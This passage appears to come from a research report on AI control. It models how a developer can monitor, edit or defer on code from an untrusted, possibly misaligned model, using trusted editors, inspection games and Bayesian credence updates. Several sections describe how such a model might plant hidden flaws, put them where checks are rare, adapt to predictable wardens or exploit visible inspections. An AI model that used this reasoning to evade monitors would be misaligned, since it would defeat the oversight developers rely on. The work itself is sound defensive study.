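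Both machines are sound and transparent, so those requirements give no reason to prefer the one that lets the later purchase through. The original example also never defined exactly which sequences were acceptable. When Bielova and Massacci wrote out their own interpretation, they found cases that the English description left open, such as a customer who pays for one apple, browses, and then pays for two. For the unpaid apple, they expected an output that neither machine produces, since it keeps the browsing that the hand-drawn machine drops.

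This is a serious problem for trusted editing, which is meant for these cases. If the refund code is good apart from one line that exposes card details, the developer wants to keep the rest. An editor guaranteed only to be sound and transparent could delete all of it.

One partial solution is to generate the monitor from the rule instead of designing it by hand. Bielova and Massacci give a procedure that does this for rules written as automata, though the resulting monitor still cuts off part of the execution. In *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions*, Aceto, Cassar and colleagues (2018) generate suppression monitors from rules written in a formal logic and prove that the monitors enforce them. Their method covers a part of the logic that expresses safety properties.

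Generating the monitor ensures that it fits the written rule, but the rule may still not express what its author meant. Schneider's rule against sending messages works only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending one, and a large program may have ways that the rule's author does not know about.

### When the rule is not exact

All these theorems assume that the monitor can tell whether a sequence obeys the policy, which is realistic for some of what language-model agents do. *AgentSpec* (2025) provides a language for users to write rules for an agent and software that enforces them while the agent runs. Ray gives two rules that a program can check exactly: a daily limit on transfers to each recipient, and a ban on sending anything after the user has revoked access. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) applies the same theory to a model's text, using exact string matching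 to withhold material before the user sees it.

Exact rules can also make an agent more useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes a test in which blocking forbidden actions raised the share of tasks completed, because they would have silently corrupted the records the agent was working on and made the task impossible to finish.

Ray's third rule is that an assistant must never email personal information to anyone outside an approved list. A program can check the list, but deciding whether a message contains personal information takes judgement, and the judge will make mistakes. Enforcing the rule therefore involves a trade-off between missed violations and wrongly blocked messages, rather than a guarantee.

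Ray measured this trade-off by having 23 AI judges score 97 ordinary instructions and 35 with harmful goals. A statistical method set each judge's threshold to keep the rate of missed violations below a target. With a target of 5%, every judge had to block everything. With a target of 10%, a judge based on the model Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of the harmful instructions but blocked 78% of the ordinary ones.

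The result for the 5% target reflects the small sample more than the quality of the judges. Each threshold was set using half of the harmful examples, or 17 to 18. This kind of method cannot certify a miss rate below 1/(*n* + 1), even for a judge that catches all *n* examples, and with 18 examples that limit is about 5.3%. Certifying 1% would take at least 99 examples, and certifying 0.1% would take 999. If the developer has to use invented flaws as examples, the guarantee applies to the untrusted model's real flaws only if they resemble the invented ones.

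Ray also placed gates around a working agent. A strict gate blocked 78% of the agent's tool calls. Harmful outcomes became much rarer, but task completion fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A gate with a larger judge blocked only 12% of calls and left task completion almost unchanged at 24.3%, but its effect on harm was too small to distinguish from chance.

Agents also differ from the programs in the classical theory because they react to the monitor. Ligatti and colleagues treat a program's actions as a fixed sequence that the monitor transforms, but a language model may propose something else when an action is blocked. Ray describes two systems that behave identically without a gate and have equally accurate judges. After a block, one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. Records of what a model does without a gate therefore cannot show how well a gate will work. A survey, *Toward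 Safe LLM Agents* (2026), finds a related weakness in that most systems verify the safety of single actions, but none reliably turns this into safety for whole tasks at scale.

The shop's developer can turn some requirements for the refund button into exact rules, such as which files it may read, but can't do this for the requirement that the code contain nothing harmful. An edit automaton releases what it has held once the sequence is certain to be acceptable. A trusted model editing the refund code never has that certainty, so it has to release the code when it judges the harm to be gone. The developer can find out how often that judgement is right only by measuring it.

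## Rewriting by a weaker language model

The shop's trusted model has flagged a new refund button. The button works, but one line of its code copies each customer's card number into a log that outside contractors can read. To edit the code instead of deferring, the trusted model has to find that line and decide that the task needs a refund to the right card and a record of the order, but not a copy of the card number. It then rewrites the line to log only the order number and runs the tests to check that refunds still go through.

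*FactCorrector* (2026), a method for correcting long factual answers, describes the usual way to split rewriting into two roles. A *critic* reads the request and the answer and gives feedback, which can be a score or a written comment. A *refine model* then uses the request, answer and feedback to write a new answer. In trusted editing, the trusted model fills both roles. A suspicion score is minimal feedback because it indicates that something may be wrong but not where.

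A weak editor can miss the logging line and return the same dangerous code with a tidier layout. It can also notice the line but keep it, because it can't tell what the line is for and removing it might break something. Or it can replace code that is correct but unfamiliar, such as a check that stops the shop refunding an order twice, with simpler code that fails, which loses the skill that made the strong model worth using.

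### Keep, edit or defer

Let *r* be the share of the untrusted model's advantage that survives editing, and *m* the chance that the harm survives. Both equal 1 if the editor returns the code untouched, and both equal 0 if it ignores the code and starts again, which is deferral.

With π, *H* and the two success rates as in the deferral inequality, the three choices have these expected values:

- keeping the output: *u*<sub>U</sub> − π*H*
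- editing it: *u*<sub>T</sub> + *r*(*u*<sub>U</sub> − *u*<sub>T</sub>) − π*mH*
- deferring: *u*<sub>T</sub>

Editing therefore beats deferral when

*r*(*u*<sub>U</sub> − *u*<sub>T</sub>) > π*mH*,

and beats keeping the output when

π(1 − *m*)*H* > (1 − *r*)(*u*<sub>U</sub> − *u*<sub>T</sub>).

Editing preserves more of the stronger model's skill than deferral does, but it can leave more harm in the output. Compared with keeping the output unchanged, it removes some of the harm but also loses some of the skill.

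With the shop's gap of 0.3, *r* = 0.8, π = 10% and *H* = 10, editing beats deferral if *m* is below 0.24, and beats keeping the output if *m* is below 0.94. An editor that left the harm in place half the time would therefore be much better than keeping the output, but worse than deferral. If *H* were 100, *m* would have to be below 0.024 for editing to beat deferral, so an editor has to be very thorough before a developer should use it on code that could do serious damage.

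For an editor with *r* = 0.8 and *m* = 0.1, editing is the best choice when π lies between about 0.7% and 24%:

| Chance that the output is harmful | Keep | Edit | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | **0.85** | 0.835 | 0.6 |
| 10% | −0.1 | **0.74** | 0.6 |
| 30% | −2.1 | 0.54 | **0.6** |

Such a middle range exists only if *m* is smaller than *r*, because a developer can get *m* = *r* without any editor. For example, keeping a random 80% of flagged outputs and deferring on the rest preserves 80% of the strong model's advantage and 80% of the harm. Editing improves on this only if it removes a larger share of the harm than of the advantage.

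The formula assumes that the editor adds no harm. The value of *r* can exceed 1 if the editor also fixes unintentional mistakes, and it is negative if the editor breaks so much working code that the result is worse than the trusted model's own attempt.

### Small models that correct larger ones

There is some reason to hope for a high *r*, because improving an answer can take less ability than writing one. Welleck and colleagues trained a separate corrector to improve another model's drafts. According to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026), their corrector could also correct a larger model about as well as one trained for that purpose.

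In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to correct other models' answers. They collected questions, answers and corrections written by GPT-4, another large model and human annotators. They kept any answer that already met their principles. They trained the small model first to copy answers unchanged and then to correct them, and found that learning to copy first improved the final results. They then used the same corrector with 11 different models without further training.

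A corrector with 7 billion parameters raised GPT-4's helpfulness by 17.5% and its harmlessness by 26.9% on the study's measures. But the helpfulness of Llama2-70B-Chat fell by 6.6% on one set of questions, and GPT-4 became slightly less reliable on a test of common misconceptions. *Stream Aligner* (2025) applies the same idea one sentence at a time, copying correct sentences and rewriting the others.

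Aligner is encouraging about weak editors in general, but less so about a trusted editor in AI control. Part of the corrector's skill came from GPT-4, so a developer who did not trust GPT-4 would need another source of corrections to train on. The study also dealt with unhelpful or unsafe answers, not with a model trying to hide something.

### Finding a mistake and fixing it

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested two steps of an edit separately: finding a mistake and correcting it. They had Google's PaLM 2 solve puzzles, such as sorting words alphabetically, in numbered steps, and recorded where the first mistake came in each of 2,186 solutions. They then asked five leading models of the time to find it. GPT-4 did best, finding it 53% of the time, although people with no special training almost always agreed on where the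 mistake was.

The researchers then told PaLM 2 where its mistake was and had it redo its work from that step. Depending on the puzzle, this corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers and spoiled at most 11% of the right ones. Restarting from a random step instead corrected 5% to 22% and spoiled 7% to 16%. In simulations, the gains exceeded the losses on most puzzles once the mistake-finder was right about 60% to 70% of the time. A small classifier trained on other puzzles found mistakes more accurately than PaLM 2 on four of the five puzzles, but its accuracy never reached 40%.

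Tyen and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle was finding the mistake. Later results suggest that fixing it is also hard, at least for weaker models. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) told models which of their answers were wrong, without giving the right ones. The strongest models could then fix their errors, but weaker ones gained mainly because they no longer changed their right answers. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), when a model was told only that its answer was wrong, it corrected 16.9% of its errors. Marking the most suspect words raised this to just 19.9%.

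Hints about where an error is can make a model less likely to correct it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested some older models on school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors without help, but only 15.5% when it was first asked to locate each error and then given its own answer as a hint. Claude 3 Haiku dropped from 29.1% to 12.8%. A third model, DeepSeek, improved, but it had made only 30 errors. GPT-3.5 detected 82% of its errors and Haiku only 10%, yet they corrected about the same share. A trusted model that is good at producing suspicion scores may therefore be bad at editing.

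The shop's developer might gain little by having the trusted model write its own refund button first and compare the suspicious one with it. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models had trouble locating errors even when given a correct solution. Breaking the work into pieces looks more promising. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) found that eight models located their own first error more reliably when they reasoned one complete step at a time than when they wrote ordinary running text. A developer could similarly require the untrusted model to write short, separate functions.

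In most of these experiments a model corrected its own work, but a trusted editor has to correct the work of a stronger model. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and logic. The checkers were more likely to miss errors in answers written by stronger models. On hard problems they also rejected more correct answers, which Zhou and colleagues link to mistakes the checkers made while working through the problems themselves. A weak editor is therefore most likely to throw out good code when the code is intricate.

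### A weaker model revises a stronger one's code

The best evidence on *r* comes from Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*. They gave 116 programming-contest problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Opus solved 106 and GPT-5.5 solved 83, so GPT-5.5 can stand in for the trusted model. GPT-5.5 then read each of Opus's programs and submitted a final version, which could be the original. It could not run any code.

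When GPT-5.5 rewrote Opus's programs, it fixed 3 of the 10 that failed and broke 13 of the 106 that worked, which left 96 working. When the models swapped roles, Opus fixed 26 of GPT-5.5's programs and broke 5.

These figures give an *r* of (96 − 83)/(106 − 83), or about 0.57. The shop would then complete about 77% of edited tasks correctly, and in the example above *m* would have to be below 0.17 for editing to beat deferral. The experiment used only one pair of models and short, self-contained problems, and the drop from 106 to 96 was only just statistically significant.

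In the same experiment, the trusted model, GPT-5.5, raised its score from 83 to 98 by revising its own drafts, which is two more correct programs than editing produced. That difference is too small to mean much, but it removes the case for editing on these problems. Deferring to the trusted model and having it revise its own work would have been at least as useful, and would have left none of the harm because it keeps none of the strong model's code. A fair comparison of deferral and editing should let the trusted model revise its own draft as well.

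Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, gives a formula that explains why revising good work is so risky. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are right before editing, *c* the share of wrong ones that the editor corrects, and γ the share of right ones that it spoils. The success rate then changes by

(1 − *p*)*c* − *p*γ,

so editing raises it only if *c* > γ*p*/(1 − *p*). At *p* = 50% the editor has to correct errors at the same rate as it spoils good work. At 90%, the shop's figure, it has to correct them at nine times that rate, and at 95% at nineteen times. GPT-5.5 broke 13 working programs when there were only 10 broken ones to fix, so even perfect corrections would not have made up for the damage. The better the untrusted model gets, the more an editor has to lose, which is a good reason to edit only flagged outputs.

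Xiang and colleagues read some of the cases by hand. In one, GPT-5.5 replaced a working method for calculating a running median with one that failed. Helpful revisions tended to fix one fault and keep the rest, while harmful ones started over. The researchers did not count how often each happened. They suggest asking the reviewer to first decide whether to intervene. Letting it run tests would also catch some of the harmful revisions. If a revision fails the tests, however, the developer should fall back on the trusted model's own version, not the original, because the original still contains whatever made it suspicious.

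A high *r* isn't always a good sign either. Reitich gave 500 arithmetic problems to two small models. On their own, Mistral solved 34.6% and Llama 3.2 solved 83.8%. When Mistral tried again with Llama's worked solutions, it solved 85.2%, which gives an *r* of about 1.03. Mistral probably improved largely by following Llama's work. A trusted model that followed suspicious code as closely would preserve the harm along with the skill, so *m* would also be close to 1.

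### Editing too much

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, measured how much code models rewrite when they need to change very little. They took 400 short Python programs that worked and inserted one or two small bugs in each, so that they knew the smallest possible repair. It never touched more than two lines. They scored each successful repair by its excess,

*E* = *d*(*M*, *C*) − *d*(*G*, *C*),

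where *C* is the buggy code, *M* the model's repair, *G* the smallest repair, and *d* the number of words and symbols that have to change to turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer version.

GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60 to fix a bug that needed only a one-line change, and its version passed the same tests as the one-line repair. Among 530 heavy rewrites that passed their tests, 64% added unrequested defensive checks, and 35% changed the function's return value or side effects. Asking the models to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced the average *E* from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the share of repairs that worked by 2.3 percentage points.

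Training can make a small model a more careful editor if the reward penalises large edits. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to repair Python programs. Rewarding it only for correct repairs raised its success rate from 86.3% to 89.8%, but lowered the share of repairs that were both correct and as small as the reference repair from 60.7% to 47.4%. A reward that also penalised large edits raised the two figures to 91.2% and 81.6%. The model made its own training data by inserting bugs into correct programs, so a developer could train a trusted editor this way without using the untrusted model's outputs.

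Researchers or models planted the bugs in these two studies but did not design them to escape review, and the editing models did not have to determine whether anything needed fixing. The experiments on puzzles, arithmetic and contest problems involve unintentional mistakes. None of these studies measures *m* for a flaw that a capable model has tried to hide.

A developer can instruct the editor to keep as much of the original as possible. This works well for accidental bugs and raises *r*, but it also encourages the editor to keep a line whose purpose it can't identify, which may be the harmful one. A broad rewrite loses more of the stronger model's skill but can remove a flaw that the editor failed to detect.

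The developer can estimate *m* by planting flaws and counting how many survive the rewrite. If none of 11 independent flaws survives, the developer can be 95% confident that *m* is below 0.24. To be equally confident that *m* is below 0.024, the limit for *H* = 100, the developer needs 124 independent flaws with none surviving. As with suspicion scores, the estimate holds for the untrusted model's own flaws only if they resemble the planted ones.

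### How far to edit

Network security researchers have studied the same choice against a deliberate opponent. *Steganography* is hiding a secret message inside an innocent one, for example in parts of an internet message that the recipient's computer ignores. *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (2021) uses the field's term *warden* for whatever guards against this. A passive warden only watches the traffic for signs of a hidden message, while an active warden changes the traffic.

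*Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens* (Fisk et al., 2002) introduced *minimal requisite fidelity*, a level of accuracy that is good enough for the people using a message but too low for a hidden message to survive. This level depends on how much a message can change before it becomes less useful. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes a system that sends all network traffic through active wardens, which preserve the open communication and remove anything superfluous or ambiguous. For example, if the recipient ignores a certain field, the warden can set it to zero in every message without having to find out which messages contained a secret.

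A trusted model could rewrite flagged code without having found a fault in it. In code that processes refunds, for example, it could delete comments, rename variables, close a network connection that refunds don't need, or replace home-made encryption with a standard library, and customers wouldn't notice. It would also remove a line that logs card numbers, because refunds work without it.

This does nothing about harm in the parts that the task needs. If the code miscalculates refunds in certain rare cases, an edit that preserves its behaviour will preserve the error. Fisk and colleagues concentrated on internet protocols because these have objectively defined meanings, unlike photographs, so it is clear what a warden can change. The refund button falls between the two. The more exactly the developer specifies what the button must do, the more of the code the trusted model can safely replace,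 and the lower *m* can be for a given *r*.

Li and Craver (2011), in *A square-root law for active wardens*, showed that when sender and recipient share no secret key, the number of errors needed to destroy a hidden message grows no faster than the square root of the length of the innocent message that carries it. If 100 errors are enough for a text of 10,000 symbols, about 1,000 are enough for a million, so the share that the warden has to change falls from 1% to 0.1%. Code has no such guarantee, because a flaw may need only one line to survive the rewrite.

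Wardens that always make the same changes are also weak because the sender can learn what gets through. *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* describes hidden channels that adjust automatically to get past new filters. If the untrusted model can see how the trusted model edits its code, the value of *m* that the developer measured earlier may now be too low.

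## Checking an opponent who expects to be checked

An untrusted model that can anticipate the developer's rules is a problem for checking as well as for editing. Suppose that 80% of the shop's past flaws were in payment code and 20% in page layout, that the two kinds of code are equally common, and that the developer has time to check half of all outputs. Checking all the payment code would have caught 80% of the past flaws, but if a misaligned model knew the rule and put every flaw in the layout code, the developer would catch none. Checking a random half of each kind would have caught only half of the past flaws, but it catches half wherever the model puts them.

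An *inspection game* is a mathematical model in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party, the inspectee, is following rules it has a reason to break. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) separates inspection from ordinary quality control because factory defects, unlike violations, are not placed deliberately. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) traces the subject to work by Dresher and Kuhn in the early 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to monitor each other's compliance with arms control agreements. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) considers an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of items, such as goods from an assembly line or seismic events that might be secret nuclear tests. The other side may have tampered with what the inspector samples from. *Inspection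 games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

### How much checking deters a violation

Suppose the inspectee gains *g* from an undetected violation, loses *c* if caught, and gets nothing for obeying. If the inspector checks with probability *p* and a check always finds a violation, the inspectee's expected gain from violating is (1 − *p*)*g* − *pc*. This is zero or less when

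*p* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *c*).

With *g* = 1 and *c* = 4, the inspector has to check 20% of the time. At that rate, the inspectee would gain 1 in four cases out of five and lose 4 in the fifth, so it would break even on average. Doubling the penalty to 8 lowers the threshold to about 11%.

If checks miss some violations, the inspector has to check more often. If a check finds only half of violations, the inspector has to check 40% of the time to catch 20% of them. If a check finds fewer than 20%, even checking everything is not enough to catch that many, and Avenhaus and Krieger show that the inspectee would then violate even when certain of being inspected.

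False alarms weaken deterrence too, because an inspectee who may be punished anyway has less to gain from obeying. Avenhaus and Okada (1992) account for this in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*. If an innocent inspectee faces a false alarm with probability α and loses *f* from it, the chance of catching a violation must be at least (*g* + α*f*)/(*g* + *c*) to deter violations. With α = 10% and *f* = 2, the 20% required in the example rises to 24%.

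The inspector may not want to keep checking often enough to deter violations. If the inspectee always obeys, checking wastes money, but if the inspector stops checking, the inspectee has a reason to violate. When neither side can commit to a strategy in advance, the game typically has a *mixed equilibrium*, in which both act at random and neither can do better by changing only its own probabilities. The inspector checks just often enough to make the inspectee indifferent between obeying and violating, and the inspectee violates just often enough to make the inspector indifferent between checking and not checking.

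In the shop example, suppose that checking an output means deferring to the trusted model. By the deferral inequality with *H* = 10, the developer is indifferent between deferring and not deferring when 3% of outputs are harmful, so in equilibrium the untrusted model would violate 3% of the time. If *H* rose to 100, the equilibrium violation rate would fall to 0.3%, but the checking rate would stay the same because it depends only on the model's payoffs.

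### A limited number of inspections

In Dresher's game, an inspector spreads *m* inspections over *n* periods. In the simplest version, the inspectee violates at most once, sees every inspection and so knows how many are left. The game ends if the inspector catches a violation. Let *W*(*n*, *m*) be the inspectee's expected gain when both sides play optimally. If there are at least as many inspections as periods left, the inspector can inspect every period, so the inspectee obeys and *W* = 0. If no inspections are left, the inspectee violates safely and *W* = *g*.

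In every other case, the inspectee's gain depends on what both sides do in the current period:

| | Inspectee obeys now | Inspectee violates now |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector checks | *W*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) | −*c* |
| Inspector does not check | *W*(*n* − 1, *m*) | *g* |

The inspector chooses *p* so that the inspectee expects the same from either column:

*p* *W*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) + (1 − *p*) *W*(*n* − 1, *m*) = (1 − *p*)*g* − *pc*.

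Both sides of this equation then equal *W*(*n*, *m*), so the solution for a long game can be built up from shorter ones.

Suppose there are two periods and one inspection, again with *g* = 1 and *c* = 4. If the inspector uses the inspection in the first period, none is left for the second, so *W*(1, 0) = 1. If the inspector saves it, the inspector will certainly check the second period, so *W*(1, 1) = 0. The equation becomes *p* = 1 − 5*p*, so *p* = 1/6. An inspectee who violates at once gains 1 with probability 5/6 and loses 4 with probability 1/6, for an average gain of 1/6. An inspectee who waits gains 1 only if the inspector has already used the inspection, so the average gain is also 1/6.

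The inspectee can therefore gain by violating, even though the inspector can check half of the periods and a 20% chance of inspection was enough in the one-period game. It gains because it can see when the inspector has used its inspection. If it could not, the inspector could choose the period by tossing a fair coin, and a violation in either period would lose the inspectee 1.5 on average. Avenhaus and Krieger show that no plan deters violation completely when there are fewer inspections than periods and the inspectee can observe them. The shop's developer would benefit if the untrusted model could not tell which of its outputs had been checked.

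Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solves the recursion for any number of periods and inspections. For a single violation with *g* = 1, let

*s*(*n*, *m*) = Σ (*n* choose *i*) *c*<sup>*m*−*i*</sup>, summed from *i* = 0 to *m*,

where (*n* choose *i*) is the number of ways to pick *i* things out of *n*. The inspector then checks the first period with probability *s*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1)/*s*(*n*, *m*), and the inspectee's expected gain is (*n* − 1 choose *m*)/*s*(*n*, *m*). With *c* = 4, this gives:

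| Periods | Inspections | Chance of checking the first period | Inspectee's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 16.7% | 0.17 |
| 3 | 1 | 14.3% | 0.29 |
| 3 | 2 | 19.4% | 0.03 |
| 10 | 2 | 12.9% | 0.36 |
| 10 | 5 | 19.7% | 0.01 |

With two inspections in ten periods, a rate of 20%, the inspectee still expects to gain 0.36. An inspector who instead checked each period independently with a probability of 20% would reduce that gain to zero, because the inspectee could never wait for the inspections to run out. But about a third of ten-period stretches would then need more than two inspections. Independent checks suit a trusted model, which can usually take on an extra review, while a fixed number is more realistic for human reviewers, whose hours are limited.

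An inspector usually doesn't know whether unchecked periods contained violations. Von Stengel studies a version of the game where the inspectee can violate several times for different rewards, and proves that the best inspection probabilities depend only on how many periods and inspections are left, provided that the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward. The shop's developer could therefore decide how often to check next without knowing how many flaws had already got through. The result no longer holds if the penalty isn't proportional, for example because the developer withdraws the model whether the flaw was large or small.

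It also matters whether getting caught ends the game. In *On the Inspection Game*, Ferguson and Melolidakis describe a firm with truckloads of toxic waste that it can dump in a river or dispose of legally at a cost. An inspector who catches the firm dumping fines it, but the firm can dump again the next day. Suppose the fine is 1, legal disposal costs 0.5 per load, and the firm has twenty loads and twenty days. If the inspector can make only one inspection, the best plan is to use it on the first day with probability one half. An inspector who uses it then can't check the remaining days, but one who waits could miss dumping on the first day. Deferral is like this if the developer replaces a flawed output and keeps using the untrusted model, but it is closer to von Stengel's game if one confirmed flaw would end the deployment.

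### Announcing the plan

*A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (Maschler, 1966) studies an inspector who can announce a random inspection plan in advance, revealing the probabilities but not which periods they will check. Only the inspector can make this kind of announcement, because the inspectee has promised to obey and cannot openly threaten to break the promise.

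Announcing the plan can make a difference because a caught violation is usually bad for both sides. The inspectee is penalized, and the inspector has to admit that the rules did not prevent the violation. Both would have preferred obedience, and the inspector can bring it about by committing to the plan. If one side's loss were always the other's gain, the announcement would make no difference.

In the game with two periods and one inspection, suppose the inspector loses 1 from an undetected violation and 0.5 from a detected one. Without an announcement, the inspector checks the first period with probability 1/6. The inspectee violates in that period with probability 2/3, by Avenhaus and Krieger's formula. The chance of a violation over both periods is 72%, and the inspector's expected loss is 0.67.

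In von Stengel's leadership game, the inspector commits to the same inspection probabilities as in the simultaneous game, but the inspectee obeys while any inspections remain. In the example, a violation happens only if the inspector uses the inspection in the first period, so the probability of a violation falls from 72% to 17%, and the inspector's expected loss falls to 0.17. The inspectee expects to gain 1/6 in both games, so the inspector does better without making the inspectee worse off.

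The inspectee obeys even when violating would be equally good for it. The inspector could make obeying strictly better by announcing a very slightly higher probability of checking, so obedience is the only response consistent with the inspector having chosen the best plan.

The commitment has to be credible, because an inspector who expects obedience is tempted to skip the inspection. Von Stengel, following Maschler, imagines the inspector using a roulette wheel to decide whether to inspect, so that the probability of inspection can be verified. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, show more generally that a leader who can commit to a strategy has equilibrium payoffs at least as high as without commitment.

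A software developer can make such a commitment more easily than a government can. The developer could run a program that randomly selects outputs for checking, with no option to turn it off. It is less certain that announcing this would affect the untrusted model. The theory assumes that the inspectee knows the plan, believes it and works out the best response. A language model may do none of these, and its behaviour may depend more on its training than on any calculation about being caught.

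### Deterrence and prevention

Even a model that did make the calculation would be deterred only by a penalty it cared about. A country that breaks a treaty may face sanctions, and a firm may be fined. A developer can retrain a misaligned model or withdraw it from use, but this is a penalty only if it would frustrate the model's aims. If *c* is zero, the threshold *g*/(*g* + *c*) is 100%, and occasional checks do not deter the model.

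The developer also cannot reliably measure *g* and *c*, and a small error in either can leave the checking rate too low to deter violations. If *c* is 3 instead of 4, the threshold is 25%, so a model that maximises its expected gain would violate at every opportunity despite a 20% chance of a check. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, has had a related difficulty. According to Avenhaus and Krieger, a fixed probability of detection can represent what is needed to deter one country, but not several countries with different incentives. The statistician Carl Bennett said that administrators who tried to use a fixed probability were looking for "a technical solution of a political problem". Similarly, a checking rate that deters one AI model may not deter its successor.

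Replacing an output prevents harm whether or not the prospect of being caught deters the model. If the developer checks a random 20% of outputs, recognises every flaw and substitutes the trusted model's work, 20% of the flaws never reach customers, even if *c* is zero. In von Stengel's formula, with ten periods, two inspections and no penalty beyond the end of the game, the inspectee's expected gain is 0.8, which is the chance that a given period goes unchecked, compared with 0.36 under the earlier penalty of 4.

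Prevention stops fewer flaws than successful deterrence, which would stop all of them at the same rate of checking. But prevention is more dependable, because its effect grows steadily with the number of checks and doesn't disappear if the developer has misjudged the model's motives.

Even a developer who relies only on prevention must allow for a model that chooses where to put its flaws. Suppose a flaw in payment code does damage worth 30 tasks, a flaw in layout code does damage worth 10, and the developer can again check half of all outputs. If the developer checked all the payment code, a model trying to do the most damage would target layout code and cause a loss of 10 per flaw. If the developer checked half of each kind, the model would target payment code and cause an expected loss of 15 per flaw. The best plan is to check 75% of the payment code and 25% of the layout code, which makes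 the expected loss 7.5 per flaw in both. More generally, a developer who defers on every output above a suspicion threshold should also check a random sample of those below it.

Avenhaus and Krieger analyse a game in which the best plan for limiting harm does not depend on motives. An inspector visits a nuclear site at the end of every year and can make one extra visit, after the first, second or third quarter. The longer a violation goes undetected, the more the operator gains. The inspector's best plan is to choose among the three dates with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, which keeps the average time to detection to at most 11/6 quarters, or five and a half months, whenever the violation starts. The inspector can choose these probabilities without knowing anything about the operator's gains and losses, but the plan deters the operator only if the penalty is more than 11/6 times the gain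 from each undetected quarter.

The shop's developer could schedule audits of existing code in the same way. An audit limits how long a planted flaw can do damage. It may also discourage the untrusted model from planting flaws, if the model acts to avoid being caught.

### When one violation is too many

The best available plan can still allow violations. In von Stengel's leadership game with ten periods, two inspections and *c* = 4, the inspections run out early 36% of the time, and the inspectee then violates without risk. That is acceptable when checking bus tickets, but not when guarding against a catastrophe.

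Deterrence is also harder when the model has more to gain from a violation. If a successful violation is worth 96 to it and the penalty is still 4, the threshold rises from 20% to 96%. A catastrophic violation might also leave the developer unable to impose the penalty. Late detection loses most of its value in that case, because an audit cannot undo the damage.

Some catastrophes require several steps, and each step gives the inspector another chance to catch the attacker. Von Stengel gives the example of repeated thefts of nuclear material, where the largest reward comes from having enough for a bomb. If five thefts are needed and the inspector independently checks each with a probability of 20%, the chance that all five go unchecked is about 33%. At 50%, it is about 3%. The extra chances help only if the inspector recognises each theft they check and can stop the rest.

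If a single output could cause the catastrophe, the developer has only one chance to catch it. Even if every check is perfect, checking 20% of outputs leaves an 80% chance that an attempt succeeds, and reducing that chance to 1% requires checking at least 99% of the outputs that could do such harm. For such work, the developer should check or replace every output, or not give the untrusted model the access it would need to cause the harm.

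## Updating credence and choosing a protocol

When no single output could cause a catastrophe, how strict a developer should be depends on their credence that the model is misaligned. The developer can build a macro-protocol that updates this credence after each piece of evidence and then uses the micro-protocol with the highest expected value.

### What an alarm is worth

The *odds* of misalignment are the probability that the model is misaligned divided by the probability that it is not, so a credence of 10% corresponds to odds of 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. By Bayes' rule,

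new odds = old odds × *L*,

where *L*, the *likelihood ratio*, is the probability of the evidence if the model is misaligned divided by its probability if the model is aligned. To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves.

Suppose an alarm means that the trusted model has flagged an output, examined it more closely and still found no innocent explanation. If an alarm is five times likelier from a misaligned model than from an aligned one, the odds rise from 1/9 to 5/9, which is a credence of 36%. A second, independent alarm raises them to 25/9, or 74%. (A developer who started at exactly zero would stay there whatever happened, which is a good reason not to start at zero.)

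Ordinary flags are much weaker evidence. The detector in the earlier example flagged 90% of harmful outputs and 5% of harmless ones, and a misaligned model made one output in twenty harmful. The detector would flag 9.25% of that model's outputs, against 5% of an aligned model's, so *L* is 1.85 and one flag raises a 10% credence to 17%. But each output that passes without a flag lowers the credence slightly. An aligned model would produce one flag in twenty outputs on average, and after twenty outputs with one flag the credence is about 8%, lower than at the start. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes the same point about safety tests. If the question is whether a model gives harmful answers 1% or 0.5% of the time, a single harmful answer in 520 is evidence for the lower rate, because a 1% rate would produce about five.

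### Why the second alarm counts for less

Multiplying the odds by five for each of two alarms is correct only if the alarms are independent, given whether the untrusted model is aligned. This is seldom true when both come from the same detector. Suppose the trusted model raises an alarm because the refund code uses an unfamiliar encryption library, then raises another because the next change uses the same library. The chance of a second alarm after the first may be 50% if the untrusted model is aligned and 60% if it is misaligned. The second alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 and raises the credence in misalignment from 36% to 40%, rather than to the 74% that multiplying by five again would give.

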